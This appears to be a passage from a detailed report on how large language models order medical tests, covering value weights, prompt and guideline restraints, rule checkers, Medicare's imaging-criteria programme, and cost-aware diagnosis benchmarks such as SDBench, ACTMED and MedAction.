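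The physicians often disagreed with one another. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them made the same choice. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the physicians' range. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

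These weights are rough. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full ranking of values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 models, though the models furthest from the physicians mostly remained so. The finding about consistency doesn't depend on the labels and probably matters more. When doctors split 55 to 45 on a dilemma, a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can find another who disagrees, but if every doctor in a hospital relies on the same model, all the patients get advice that favours the same side.

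A patient's stated wishes may not correct this. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested four models on two cases, adding statements such as a preference for quality of life over length of life. The models' answers mentioned the patient's values every time, but their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive it was. With no preference stated, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5 on that scale, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. This was a small pilot in which the models scored their own advice, and a small shift is sometimes correct. Still, a model's statement that it has considered the patient's wishes is poor evidence that they made much difference to its advice.

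Kohane and others have proposed a "Values In the Model" label, somewhat like the nutrition label on food. According to *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, the label would report how a system behaves on a library of value-laden cases. It could show, for example, that the system's choices match those of most insurers but not those of most patients. Basu found that GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case, so one score per model would not be enough. The growth hormone example suggests that the label would also have to describe the product as the hospital or insurer has set it up, including its hidden instructions, because a change of role can reverse a model's advice. Someone would have to retest the product whenever those instructions changed.

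## Can instructions and written guidelines restrain what an AI orders?

Suppose a hospital allows an MRI for low back pain only if the patient has a warning sign of something serious, such as a history of cancer, a fever or new trouble passing urine. The hospital can give an AI system this rule in four ways without retraining the model. From weakest to strictest, it can put an instruction in the prompt, supply the guideline with each case, run a separate program that checks every order, or let the model choose only from a fixed list.

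Back pain is a useful test of written guidelines because the rule is simple: don't order early imaging for a patient without warning signs. Back pain also accounts for some of the highest health spending in the United States, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Says Urgent Care X-ray May Offer Promising Path* (2026). An AI system might draft a plan that includes an MRI of the lower spine for a 52-year-old man who has had back pain for two weeks and has no warning signs. Most pain like his settles within weeks, and the scan may well show worn discs unrelated to the pain. The rule uses the absence of warning signs as a stand-in for a pre-test probability below the testing threshold. Written rules usually work this way, using facts that can be checked in place of an unobservable probability.

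### An instruction in the prompt

The hospital writes an instruction, such as "suggest a scan only if absolutely required", and the software adds it to every case. The model then produces a plan based on both the instruction and the case. An instruction can state any rule that can be put into words, including exceptions, but nothing forces the model to follow it, and the meaning of "required" is left to the model. For the man with back pain, the model would probably drop the MRI.

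But it can also drop tests that patients need. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, tested this on real notes from a San Francisco emergency department. This is the study behind Healio's report on an overly cautious ChatGPT. The researchers gave the models only each patient's history and physical examination, asked whether the patient needed a scan or X-ray, and compared the answers with what the treating doctors had ordered. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's results under four prompts for 1,000 typical patients, 630 of whom had imaging.

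| | Imaging suggested but not ordered by the doctors | Imaging ordered by the doctors but not suggested | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 188 | 68 | 74% |
| "Only if absolutely required" | 128 | 127 | 74% |
| No limit on the answer's length | 112 | 149 | 74% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 147 | 109 | 74% |
| Resident physician, plain question | 109 | 103 | 79% |

With the stricter wording, the model ordered 60 fewer apparently unneeded scans but missed 59 more needed ones. That is an improvement only if missing a needed scan is no worse than doing an unneeded one, and few doctors would accept that. The prompt made the model less likely to order scans but no better at identifying which patients needed them. The resident physician made fewer errors of both kinds than the model did with the stricter prompt.

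The doctors' orders are an imperfect standard, since some of those 59 scans may have been needless too, and GPT-4-turbo is now an old model. But the result gives reason for caution about Aran and colleagues' parsimonious prompt. It cut most of the excess cost, but the study did not measure whether ordering less harmed patients.

Prompts work better when the model only has to recall a published rule. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026), in *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, asked 35 models about all 142 recommendations that the US Preventive Services Task Force had published by May 2025. Each question came from a simulated user in the relevant group, such as a 70-year-old man who had smoked and wondered about screening for a swollen aorta. Another LLM judged whether each answer matched the recommendation.

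The best model matched 66.9% of the time in 2025 and 87.8% in 2026. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning raised the highest rate to 96.0%. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt, since the worst model in 2026 matched only 50.4% of the time with the ordinary question.

Most mismatches were noncommittal answers. These are safer than wrong answers but do little to restrain testing. The Task Force recommends against 22 of the services, and a patient who asks about one of them and is told "discuss it with your doctor" may well end up having it. The questions also included the facts that decide each case, so the study tested whether models can apply the rules to given facts, but not whether they can gather the facts needed to tell which rule applies.

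A prompt can also set a time limit. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), Avnat, Yanko and colleagues had seven models choose which preventive services to raise with two invented patients, in either a 40-minute visit or one with 5 minutes for prevention. Physicians had answered the same survey in 2017. With less time, the typical number of services chosen fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. The average benefit of each chosen service rose from 1.10 to 1.42 life-years for the first patient and from 1.33 to 1.76 for the second, so models and physicians tended to keep the more valuable services.

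The limit therefore made the models prioritize, but they largely chose what doctors already prioritized. But physicians were divided over diet, exercise and weight advice in the short visit, with 38% giving it priority, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians played by the models. That advice was among the services with high expected benefit. A budget in the prompt limits the number of services a model recommends much more effectively than it controls which ones the model leaves out.

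Instructions can also fail in the cases where they matter most. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* describes a test in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 were prompted to avoid advice that US regulators would treat as the work of a medical device, such as a specific treatment in an emergency. Both models followed this instruction in their final answers about preventive care, but in emergencies they still recommended specific treatments, such as intravenous antibiotics for sepsis. A doctor might welcome that advice, but a hospital could not have relied on the instruction to prevent it.

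### Guideline text supplied with the case

A hospital can't fit a rule for every symptom into one prompt, but software can search a library of guidelines when a case arrives and add the relevant ones to the prompt with the patient's details. For the man with back pain, the prompt would include the advice on when to scan and its list of warning signs, so the model would not have to rely on what it learned in training or on a vague word like "required".

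The best evidence on how well this works comes from Google researchers. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 436 articles in *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. An LLM turned each article into a list of criteria and a branching decision tree, then wrote patient cases that followed particular branches. Automated checks compared every step with the original text. The test has 3,200 core cases, plus others that isolate differences between countries or between old and new editions.

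Another LLM graded each plan on a four-point scale. It gave the same score as physicians on 178 of 200 plans. A test ordered too early is a minor deviation, and a missed sign of a life-threatening condition is a major one. The main result, adherence, is the share of plans with the top score, so a premature back scan and a missed emergency count equally as failures.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the seven models, scored 83.1% without help. Given exactly the right excerpt, it scored 96.2%, eliminating more than three quarters of its failures. Letting models search the web added only 0.8 percentage points on average.

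The 96.2% figure depends on somebody first finding the right excerpt. When the model had to choose up to five articles by title, it picked the right one in 88.8% of cases about which tests to order, but in only 56.1% of cases where the diagnosis was not yet known. "Back pain" could match an article on strained muscles, kidney stones or a spinal infection, and a model that picks the wrong one will follow the wrong rule.

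All seven models did worse with the full article than with a short excerpt, even when it was the right article. Bergamaschi and colleagues suggest that the cause is the article's advice for other kinds of patient. Some of the remaining errors occurred when a model based its answer on a striking detail of the case instead of a numerical cut-off in the text. A hospital that writes "test only above 3.5%" into its guideline should therefore check that the model applies the cut-off.

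Giving a model an out-of-date guideline is worse than giving it none. On cases where the advice had recently changed, the models averaged 70.9% without a guideline. The new edition raised this average by 15 points, while the old edition lowered every model's score to well below its unaided level. The edition for the wrong country had the same effect. Because the models follow the guideline they are given, a hospital can steer them towards local practice, but someone has to keep the guidelines current.

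Guidelines also add tests. The most common failures on investigations and treatment included leaving out something the article recommended. Nine primary care physicians followed the reference advice in 50.5% of 200 cases on their own and in 70.0% after seeing a recommendation from an AI that used web search rather than the articles themselves. The increase came mostly from added diagnoses, tests, drugs and referrals. Some of those additions were surely right, but the study did not measure their cost. Google also used its own models to write the cases, answer them and grade the answers, so a check with other companies' models would make the results more convincing.

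Even the right text can give way to pressure, as it did when Peng and colleagues' simulated patients kept asking for a head scan.

### A separate checker

A checker is ordinary software that compares the model's order with coded criteria before the order is sent, so the model no longer makes the decision alone. The checker reports that the order fits the criteria, that it doesn't fit, or that no criterion applies. For the man with back pain, it finds "low back pain, two weeks, no warning signs" and rejects the MRI every time, however the request is worded and however often the patient asks.

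Such a rule is reliable, but it can use only facts that someone has coded, such as age, diagnosis or the length of the illness. A checker that runs only when there is an order also can't catch a test the model failed to order. And someone has to decide what happens to orders that no criterion covers. Approving them all would let through any unnecessary tests among them, while rejecting them all would deny tests to patients with unusual problems.

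The American College of Radiology publishes the best-known criteria for choosing scans. They covered 224 topics in June 2024, but fewer than 1% of physicians in one survey consulted them first when ordering a scan. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) therefore used an LLM to help apply them. The LLM reads a short summary of the patient and names the topic that fits best, and ordinary code then looks up the scan for that topic. This restricts the LLM more than a checker that only reviews its choice, because the LLM never names a scan.

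Across five sets of cases, the method chose appropriate scans far more often than the same model did when asked directly for a scan, and it reduced unneeded and missed scans. The researchers then compared its choices with the scans doctors had ordered for 117 emergency patients.

| | Doctors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with criteria | Llama 3 with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen scans that experts judged appropriate | 39.3% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
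| Patients with an unneeded scan | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Patients who missed a needed scan | 6.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Scans per patient | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

The system mostly chose more suitable scans rather than fewer scans. The difference in unneeded scans was about one patient, and the version with Claude ordered 30% more scans than the doctors. The accuracy gain also depends on the set-up. *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), an earlier version of the work with a somewhat different design and sample, put Claude's accuracy at 40.8%, barely above the doctors' 39.0%.

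Simplifying a rule to code it into software can change what it recommends. The criteria for a suspected blood clot in the lung have four versions. A patient with a low or intermediate chance of a clot and a negative blood test needs no scan, while one with a high chance needs a CT or a similar scan. Yao and colleagues kept one version per topic, and for blood clots they kept the high-risk one. Their software would therefore recommend a scan for every patient it assigned to that topic, including those for whom the original criteria advise against it. A single entry for low back pain would have the same fault, since it would give the same answer whether or not the patient had warning signs.

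The researchers also excluded 719 of the 2,513 cases they collected because the criteria contained no guidance for them, so more than a quarter of the patients would have needed another rule.

In a further experiment, 23 medical students and 7 junior doctors ordered scans for 50 simulated patients, at about one patient a minute. They chose an appropriate scan 15.8% of the time alone and 25.0% of the time with the system's advice. The rates of unneeded and missed scans did not change significantly. This suggests that good criteria have a limited effect when people are free to ignore them.

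### Medicare's attempt to make doctors check

Under a 2014 law, the United States once planned to require doctors to consult approved software before ordering most advanced scans (CT, MRI, PET or nuclear medicine) for Medicare patients, who are mostly older people. According to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from the agency that runs Medicare, the software would report whether the order met the criteria for appropriate use or whether no criteria applied.

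The doctor with the back pain patient would have learned that the MRI did not meet the criteria, but could still have ordered it, because payment only required the doctor to consult them. Only doctors whose ordering departed far from the criteria would eventually have needed prior authorisation.

The difficulty was proving that the consultation had happened. One doctor orders the scan, but a radiologist or hospital usually performs it and bills Medicare, and the claim had to include a record of the first doctor's consultation. According to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Pauses AUC Program For Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2023), this real-time reporting on claims proved an insurmountable barrier. Medical societies had also fought the programme as an administrative burden. One of the leaders of that opposition was the American Society of Nuclear Cardiology (ASNC), whose members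 work with some of the scans the programme covered.

The programme was voluntary from July 2018 and ran as a test from 2020, and CMS did not refuse payment for missing records. CMS put off the penalties several times, then paused the programme and withdrew its regulations from January 2024, with no date set for a restart. Because the penalties never began, the programme's failure provides little evidence about whether checking orders against criteria would have reduced needless scans.

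Congress may revive Medicare's oversight of medical imaging. AuntMinnie's *Bipartisan bill revives Medicare medical imaging oversight* describes a Senate bill under which doctors would attest that they had reviewed the criteria, and CMS would audit them afterwards. AuntMinnie's *Societies applaud introduction of Patients First Act* reports that a House bill introduced in July 2026 includes the same plan. An AI ordering system could make the record-keeping easier by logging the criterion it used when it drafts the order, though the log would still have to reach whoever submits the claim.

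### A closed list

With a closed list, the software accepts only answers from a set of permitted options. For back pain without warning signs, these might be exercise advice, a painkiller, a review in six weeks and referral to a doctor. The model can't order the MRI because it isn't on the list. This is the only one of the four methods that rules out an unwanted test completely, provided the software enforces the list and doesn't just describe it in the prompt.

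A list of permitted orders limits what the model may order but not when. If the list includes a routine blood panel, the model can still order one for every patient. The list also doesn't help a patient who needs something that isn't on it, so its most important item is the option to hand the case to a person.

The same approach could work for drugs. An AI system that issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit could be limited to a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It then couldn't prescribe isotretinoin capsules, which work well for severe acne but can cause serious birth defects.

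Suppose also that a physician approves each of the AI's prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews its decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The physician can prevent mistakes during the first stage, but after that can only find them once the patient has the prescription.

Checking this many patients would reveal common errors but could miss rare ones. If physicians found no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 500 patients without a mistake it could still be as high as about 0.6%. An error that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but a hospital that used the same stages for back pain would have to allow for the rare patient who needs urgent spinal surgery, and would probably want a doctor to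 approve decisions for much longer.

### When the warning sign is only in the notes

Suppose the same man told the nurse he had not been able to pass urine since the night before, and she typed this into her notes. Something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of his spine, so he needs an urgent MRI. Without prompt surgery, he could permanently lose control of his bladder. The coded part of his record still shows only his age, two weeks of low back pain and no history of cancer.

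A model given only a prompt can read the note and order the scan, as long as the software includes the note in the case. But an instruction to scan only when "absolutely required" also makes the model more likely to miss patients like him. Supplying the guideline should help if the excerpt contains the list of warning signs, because the model can then match the nurse's words to that list. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that even with the correct excerpt, models sometimes failed because they needed information from another section of the article.

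A checker that reads only coded fields will reject the scan. The same consistency that prevents needless scans will make it repeat this dangerous error for every patient like him. Software that reads free text can still miss the detail if it reads the wrong text. The program in *Clinical language search algorithm from free-text* (Chaudhari, Chillakuru and colleagues, 2022) matches the reason a doctor writes on a scan request to the radiology criteria, so it would miss the nurse's note unless the doctor repeated it there. Yao and colleagues took most of their test summaries from the first sentence of a longer text, which could easily omit a detail like this.

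With the closed list, the AI can't order him an MRI. He is safe only if it reads the note and selects "send to a doctor", and the doctor sees him that day.

It is probably best to have an LLM search the notes for warning signs and ordinary code apply the rule. Suppose an AI system proposes an MRI for 1,000 patients with back pain, and 20 of them have a real warning sign. For 8 of those 20, the sign appears only in free text. A checker that reads only coded fields would stop 980 needless scans but also 8 urgent ones. An LLM that reads the notes might find 7 of those 8 but wrongly flag 30 patients who have no warning sign, perhaps because it misreads "no trouble passing urine" or a relative's cancer as one.

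If the software approved every flagged scan, the hospital would do 30 more needless scans and miss 7 fewer urgent ones. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a needless scan, which it clearly is when a miss could leave the patient incontinent. The hospital could do better by having a doctor read the 37 flagged notes straight away, since a person can usually tell in a minute whose cancer the note describes.

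## Can an AI be trained to weigh a test's cost against its value?

Prompts, guidelines, checkers and closed lists restrain an AI system from outside. Another approach is to give the system the price of each test and have it work out whether the result is likely to be worth the money.

One approach treats diagnosis as a series of choices. At each step, a doctor or an AI system can ask the patient a question, order a test, or stop and give a diagnosis. Tests are usually expensive, unlike questions, but stopping too early risks a wrong diagnosis.

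### The cost-weighted objective

The usual way to balance these is to maximise

expected accuracy − w × expected spending

Accuracy here is the chance that the final diagnosis is right, and the cost weight w is how much accuracy the system should give up to save a dollar. The system orders a test when the expected gain in accuracy is larger than w times the test's price.

Suppose a system has a 70% chance of being right. A $400 test would raise that to 80%, and a $1,500 scan after the test would raise it to 88%.

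| | Gain in accuracy | Charge at 1 per $10,000 | Charge at 1 per $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 test | 0.10 | 0.04 (order) | 0.02 (order) |
| $1,500 scan | 0.08 | 0.15 (stop) | 0.075 (order) |

A cost weight of 1 per $10,000 means paying up to $10,000 for one more correct diagnosis. The scan costs $1,500 / 0.08, or $18,750, for each extra correct diagnosis, so the system orders it at the second weight but not the first. Whoever is responsible for the whole budget should choose the weight.

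This objective counts every correct diagnosis equally, although some help patients far more than others. If a correct diagnosis leads to treatment worth half a QALY, and the health system pays £25,000 per QALY, the diagnosis is worth £12,500. If no treatment exists, it may be worth a few hundred pounds. A system trained with one cost weight for all diseases will therefore tend to spend too much on tests for untreatable diseases and too little on tests for curable ones. Using the same penalty for every missed disease tends to cause the same problem.

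The system also has to estimate the gain before it sees the result, so overconfidence leads to under-ordering. If it wrongly puts the probability that its diagnosis is right at 97%, it will estimate every test's gain at 0.03 or less. At the first weight, it would then not order the $400 test, whose cost counts as 0.04. This is a risk because chatbots often report high confidence when they are wrong.

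### A fixed budget instead

A hospital could instead set a spending limit and ask for the most accurate diagnosis within it. A limit of $1,000 per patient allows the test but not the scan, which is the same result as with the first cost weight. A limit of $2,000 allows both, as the second weight does. The cost weight is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, meaning the gain in accuracy from one more dollar.

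A cost weight and a per-patient spending limit give different results when some patients would benefit more from a scan than others. Suppose a second patient has had the same $400 test, but the scan would raise accuracy by 0.30 for this patient. With a cost weight of 1 per $10,000, the system scans only the second patient and spends $2,300 on the pair, an average of $1,150 each. A limit of $1,150 per patient would rule out both scans. Raising the limit to $1,900 would allow both, including the one that isn't worth its price. A cost weight therefore gets more correct diagnoses from a shared budget, but the hospital can't know in advance exactly how much it will spend.

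### Microsoft's benchmark

The best-known test of this idea is Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

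A second LLM, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the player asks for. In early trials it answered "not available" when the published case did not mention a test. This hinted that the player was on the wrong track, so the researchers had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result instead. A third LLM scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's care would be largely the same as with the true diagnosis.

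Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a visit. Test prices come from a list that a large US health system published in 2023.

### A panel of five roles

Microsoft's own player is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one LLM plays five doctors. In each round:

1. "Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities.
2. "Dr. Test-Chooser" proposes up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
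3. "Dr. Challenger" looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could disprove it.
4. "Dr. Stewardship" guards spending, by suggesting cheaper tests that would be equally informative and vetoing expensive ones that would reveal little.
5. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then debates and agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, another LLM call estimates the total cost so far and the price of each proposed test, and the panel can then cancel tests. The ensemble version runs several panels without a budget and has another panel choose the best diagnosis. Two simpler versions order no tests. One answers from the opening summary, and the other can only ask questions.

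| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Orchestrator with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the comparison isn't biased in their favor.

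Among models working alone, the more accurate ones generally spent more. Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' low spending as a false economy, because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one. The budgeted orchestrator, however, was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the cost.

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test for toxic alcohols, at a total cost of $795.

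Part of the saving may reflect the unaided models' instructions, which were to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of cost. A fairer comparison would use o3 alone with an instruction to be frugal, since a similar instruction removed most of the excess spending in Aran and colleagues' study. The figures also don't separate the effect of "Dr. Stewardship" from that of the other four roles.

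The best version depends on the cost weight. The ensemble costs $4,788 more per case than the budgeted version and gets 5.6 more cases right in every 100, or about $85,500 for each extra correct diagnosis. A hospital should use the ensemble if it is willing to pay more than that, and the budgeted version otherwise.

The version without a budget is not the best choice at any cost weight, although it is the most accurate single version that costs less than $5,000 per case. A hospital with that much to spend could do slightly better by using the budgeted version for half its patients and the ensemble for the rest, which would cost $4,790 per case and diagnose 82.7% correctly. These differences are uncertain, since two percentage points are only about six of the 304 cases.

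### The paper behind the 83% figure

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (1 November 2026) reported that a Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases. The study behind the article is a newer version of the 2025 paper, published under the same title in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's page for the benchmark, *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), gives the full citation.

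The new version answers some criticisms of the old one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

| | Orchestrator | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

In 2025 the physicians could not look anything up, because a search might have led them to the published case. Textbooks and online references raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they were still 47 points behind the orchestrator.

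The researchers also added more typical cases from emergency departments. The orchestrator scored 80% on these and physicians 47%, a smaller lead than on the complex cases but still a wide one. A version designed to save money correctly diagnosed 81% of the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

A Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), notes that, in the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the orchestrator. The best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

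The panel still helped GPT-5 in some cases. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and gave a vague explanation that combined several causes. The orchestrator identified that the patient had had a gastric bypass and rarely ate fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a blood test for vitamin C.

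### Would the savings carry over to ordinary patients?

The main objection is that the 304 complex cases include no patients who were healthy or had a minor illness. The journal chose the cases because they were difficult and instructive. Each one has a disease to find, so further testing is usually worthwhile. Most patients in a clinic need a system that stops ordering tests at the right point. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives.

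Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness, and 10 have a serious disease. A system that spent $2,396 on each person and found 80% of the serious cases would spend about $300,000 per case found. A good system would stop testing most of these patients much sooner, but nobody can tell from the benchmark whether this one would. In the more ordinary visits that Aran and colleagues studied, physicians ordered tests and referrals worth an average of $97, so a system would have far less to save and much more room to overspend.

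The comparison with physicians' spending is also weaker than it looks. The 21 physicians in the 2025 study were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Their $2,963 mostly paid for work-ups that ended in a wrong diagnosis, and in practice the specialist's tests would have added to that cost. The *Science* study also compared the orchestrator with individual physicians, not specialist teams.

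List prices are also a problem because the price used can change which test is worth ordering. Nori and colleagues argue that their estimates are still useful for comparisons because they apply the same prices to everyone. But if an insurer has negotiated the $1,500 scan down to $700, the scan's penalty at 1 per $10,000 falls from 0.15 to 0.07. That is less than the gain of 0.08, so the system should order the scan.

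According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the orchestrator and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study could show how the system behaves with people who have nothing seriously wrong.

### Choosing the test that shifts the diagnosis most

The orchestrator weighs cost through a debate in words, whereas ACTMED, the system described in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025), uses arithmetic. An LLM first estimates the probability that the patient has the disease. For each available test, it then generates a range of plausible results and estimates the new probability after each one. ACTMED calculates the average amount by which these results would move the probability and divides it by the logarithm of the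 test's cost. A clinician then reviews the highest-scoring test. Once the real result arrives, the process starts again.

If the probability moves from p to q, the size of the shift is

q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose a patient has a 30% chance of disease, and the choice is between a scan and a blood test.

| | $1,500 scan | $20 blood test |
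|---|---|---|
| Possible results | 25% chance of moving to 75%, otherwise to 15% | Equal chances of moving to 40% or 20% |
| Average shift | 0.153 | 0.024 |
| ACTMED's score | 0.021 | 0.008 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.125 | 0 |

ACTMED chooses the scan, even though it costs 75 times as much for about six times the shift. The logarithm shrinks differences in price, so a $10,000 test counts as only twice as expensive as a $100 one. The score also depends on the currency unit. If prices were entered in cents, the $10,000 test would count as only one and a half times as expensive.

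The scan is still the better choice. The blood test changes the probability of disease, but "no disease" remains more likely whatever the result, so the test can't change the diagnosis. A system that chose tests only by information per dollar would have picked the blood test.

The more serious weakness is that ACTMED's stopping rule leaves out the price. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues start from the cost-weighted objective, but their rule allows another test whenever the expected shift is large enough relative to how far the patient is from a 50% chance of disease. In this example, the threshold is at most 0.087 at the strictest setting, so the scan passes whether it costs $1,500 or $15,000. Under the cost-weighted objective, a $1,500 scan that adds 0.125 is worth ordering only if a correct diagnosis is worth at least $12,000. ACTMED's price term therefore affects which test comes next but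 not whether to order one. The 50% cut-off also gives a missed disease the same weight as a false alarm, which is wrong for most serious diseases.

ACTMED depends on how well the LLM simulates test results. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared GPT-4o's simulated laboratory values with real ones in datasets on kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance ranged from 0.08 for kidney disease to 0.13 for hepatitis C, and the hepatitis C distances varied widely between tests. The researchers report that ACTMED can improve accuracy and use of resources. However, a model could reproduce the spread of results across a population and still predict poorly for an individual patient, and the choice of test depends on the individual prediction.

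### Training on simulated work-ups

*MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the underlying model to choose tests, which neither the orchestrator nor ACTMED does. The researchers converted 2,896 published case reports into simulations in which a model sees the patient's first symptoms and has to order tests to learn more. Two stronger models worked through the cases, and the researchers kept the parts where the tests had moved the leading diagnosis towards the correct one. They then trained a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the resulting 32,681 examples.

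Its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on one benchmark and from 46% to 69% on a harder set of rare diseases. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 82%. A clinician who did not know which model was which then reviewed 100 of the harder cases.

| | Before training | After training | OpenAI's o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 44% | 66% | 59% |
| Appropriate tests | 39.9% | 66.5% | 48.3% |
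| Redundant tests | 49.1% | 18.4% | 35.8% |
| Safe tests | 89.6% | 89.0% | 86.1% |

Training more than halved the share of redundant tests and made the model more accurate. This is encouraging, but it rests on one clinician's judgement. Imitating the idealised work-ups in case reports did not help. Every test in those work-ups produces a useful result, and a model trained on them got stuck when a test was unavailable.

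In a later extension, Hsu and colleagues trained a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, on the same examples and then added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many work-ups and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. After both stages, its accuracy rose from 46% to 77% on the first benchmark and from 45% to 73% on the second.

The reward gives 1 point for a correct diagnosis and up to 0.4 for well-chosen tests, with small adjustments for repeated tests and format. A test earns credit if the case report mentions it and the model's diagnosis is no further from the correct one afterwards. The score for tests is the number of credited tests divided by the number of different tests that the model ordered or the report mentions.

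No part of this reward depends on price, and a needless test doesn't always lower it. Suppose the report mentions five tests and the model orders four, three that earn credit and one that isn't in the report. The score is 3/6, or 0.5, which the cap reduces to 0.4. Another test that isn't in the report lowers the score to 3/7, or 0.43, which is still above the cap, so the reward stays at 0.4 whether that test is a $20 blood count or a $1,500 scan. The model probably ordered few tests partly because of other limits. It could order only one test per turn for at most eight turns, and it was told that two to four tests are usually enough.

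Adding prices to the reward would require only one more term. At a cost weight of 1 per $20,000, the reward would fall by 0.075 for the scan and 0.001 for the blood count. There seems to be no technical obstacle, but the results would depend on the training cases. A model trained only on case reports of real disease would never learn when a patient needs no tests.

Training would also build a fixed weight for cost into the model. If a hospital's budget changed, it would need a new version or a model trained to follow many different weights. Putting the new weight in the prompt may not be enough, since most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested responded incoherently when told how much worse one error was than another. A spending limit like the orchestrator's is easier to change.

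### Accurate answers and efficient questions

Rewarding accuracy does not necessarily make a model gather information efficiently. *CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests accuracy and efficiency separately, using records of 3,509 real hospital admissions. The model acts as the doctor in charge. At each stage of the patient's stay, it questions four LLM agents representing the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the archive of past records, then commits to diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

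Lu and colleagues scored the decisions by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, with partial credit for near matches such as a drug of the same class. They scored information gathering by how many of the important facts the model obtained and how efficiently. The best of seven models reached an F1 of only 0.31 for its decisions, and a model's decision score poorly predicted its information-gathering score. Models also kept asking redundant questions as cases went on.

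The models were much better at identifying the diagnoses at discharge (0.51) than at choosing what to do for the patient (0.17). A training objective based on diagnostic accuracy therefore rewards what models already do relatively well and leaves out the decisions they handle worst.

The scores may be too harsh because they compare the models' decisions with those of the hospital's doctors, so a model that sensibly withheld a drug the doctors gave would lose marks. But the software gave the models the number of decisions of each type to make, which made the task easier than real practice.

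### What a price list leaves out

Nori and colleagues use money as a stand-in for other burdens, such as invasiveness and delay, though they acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider these directly. Money can easily fail as a substitute. If a gain of 1 is worth $20,000, the earlier scan's gain of 0.08 is worth $1,600. The scan costs $1,500, so any additional burden worth more than $100 should reverse the decision.

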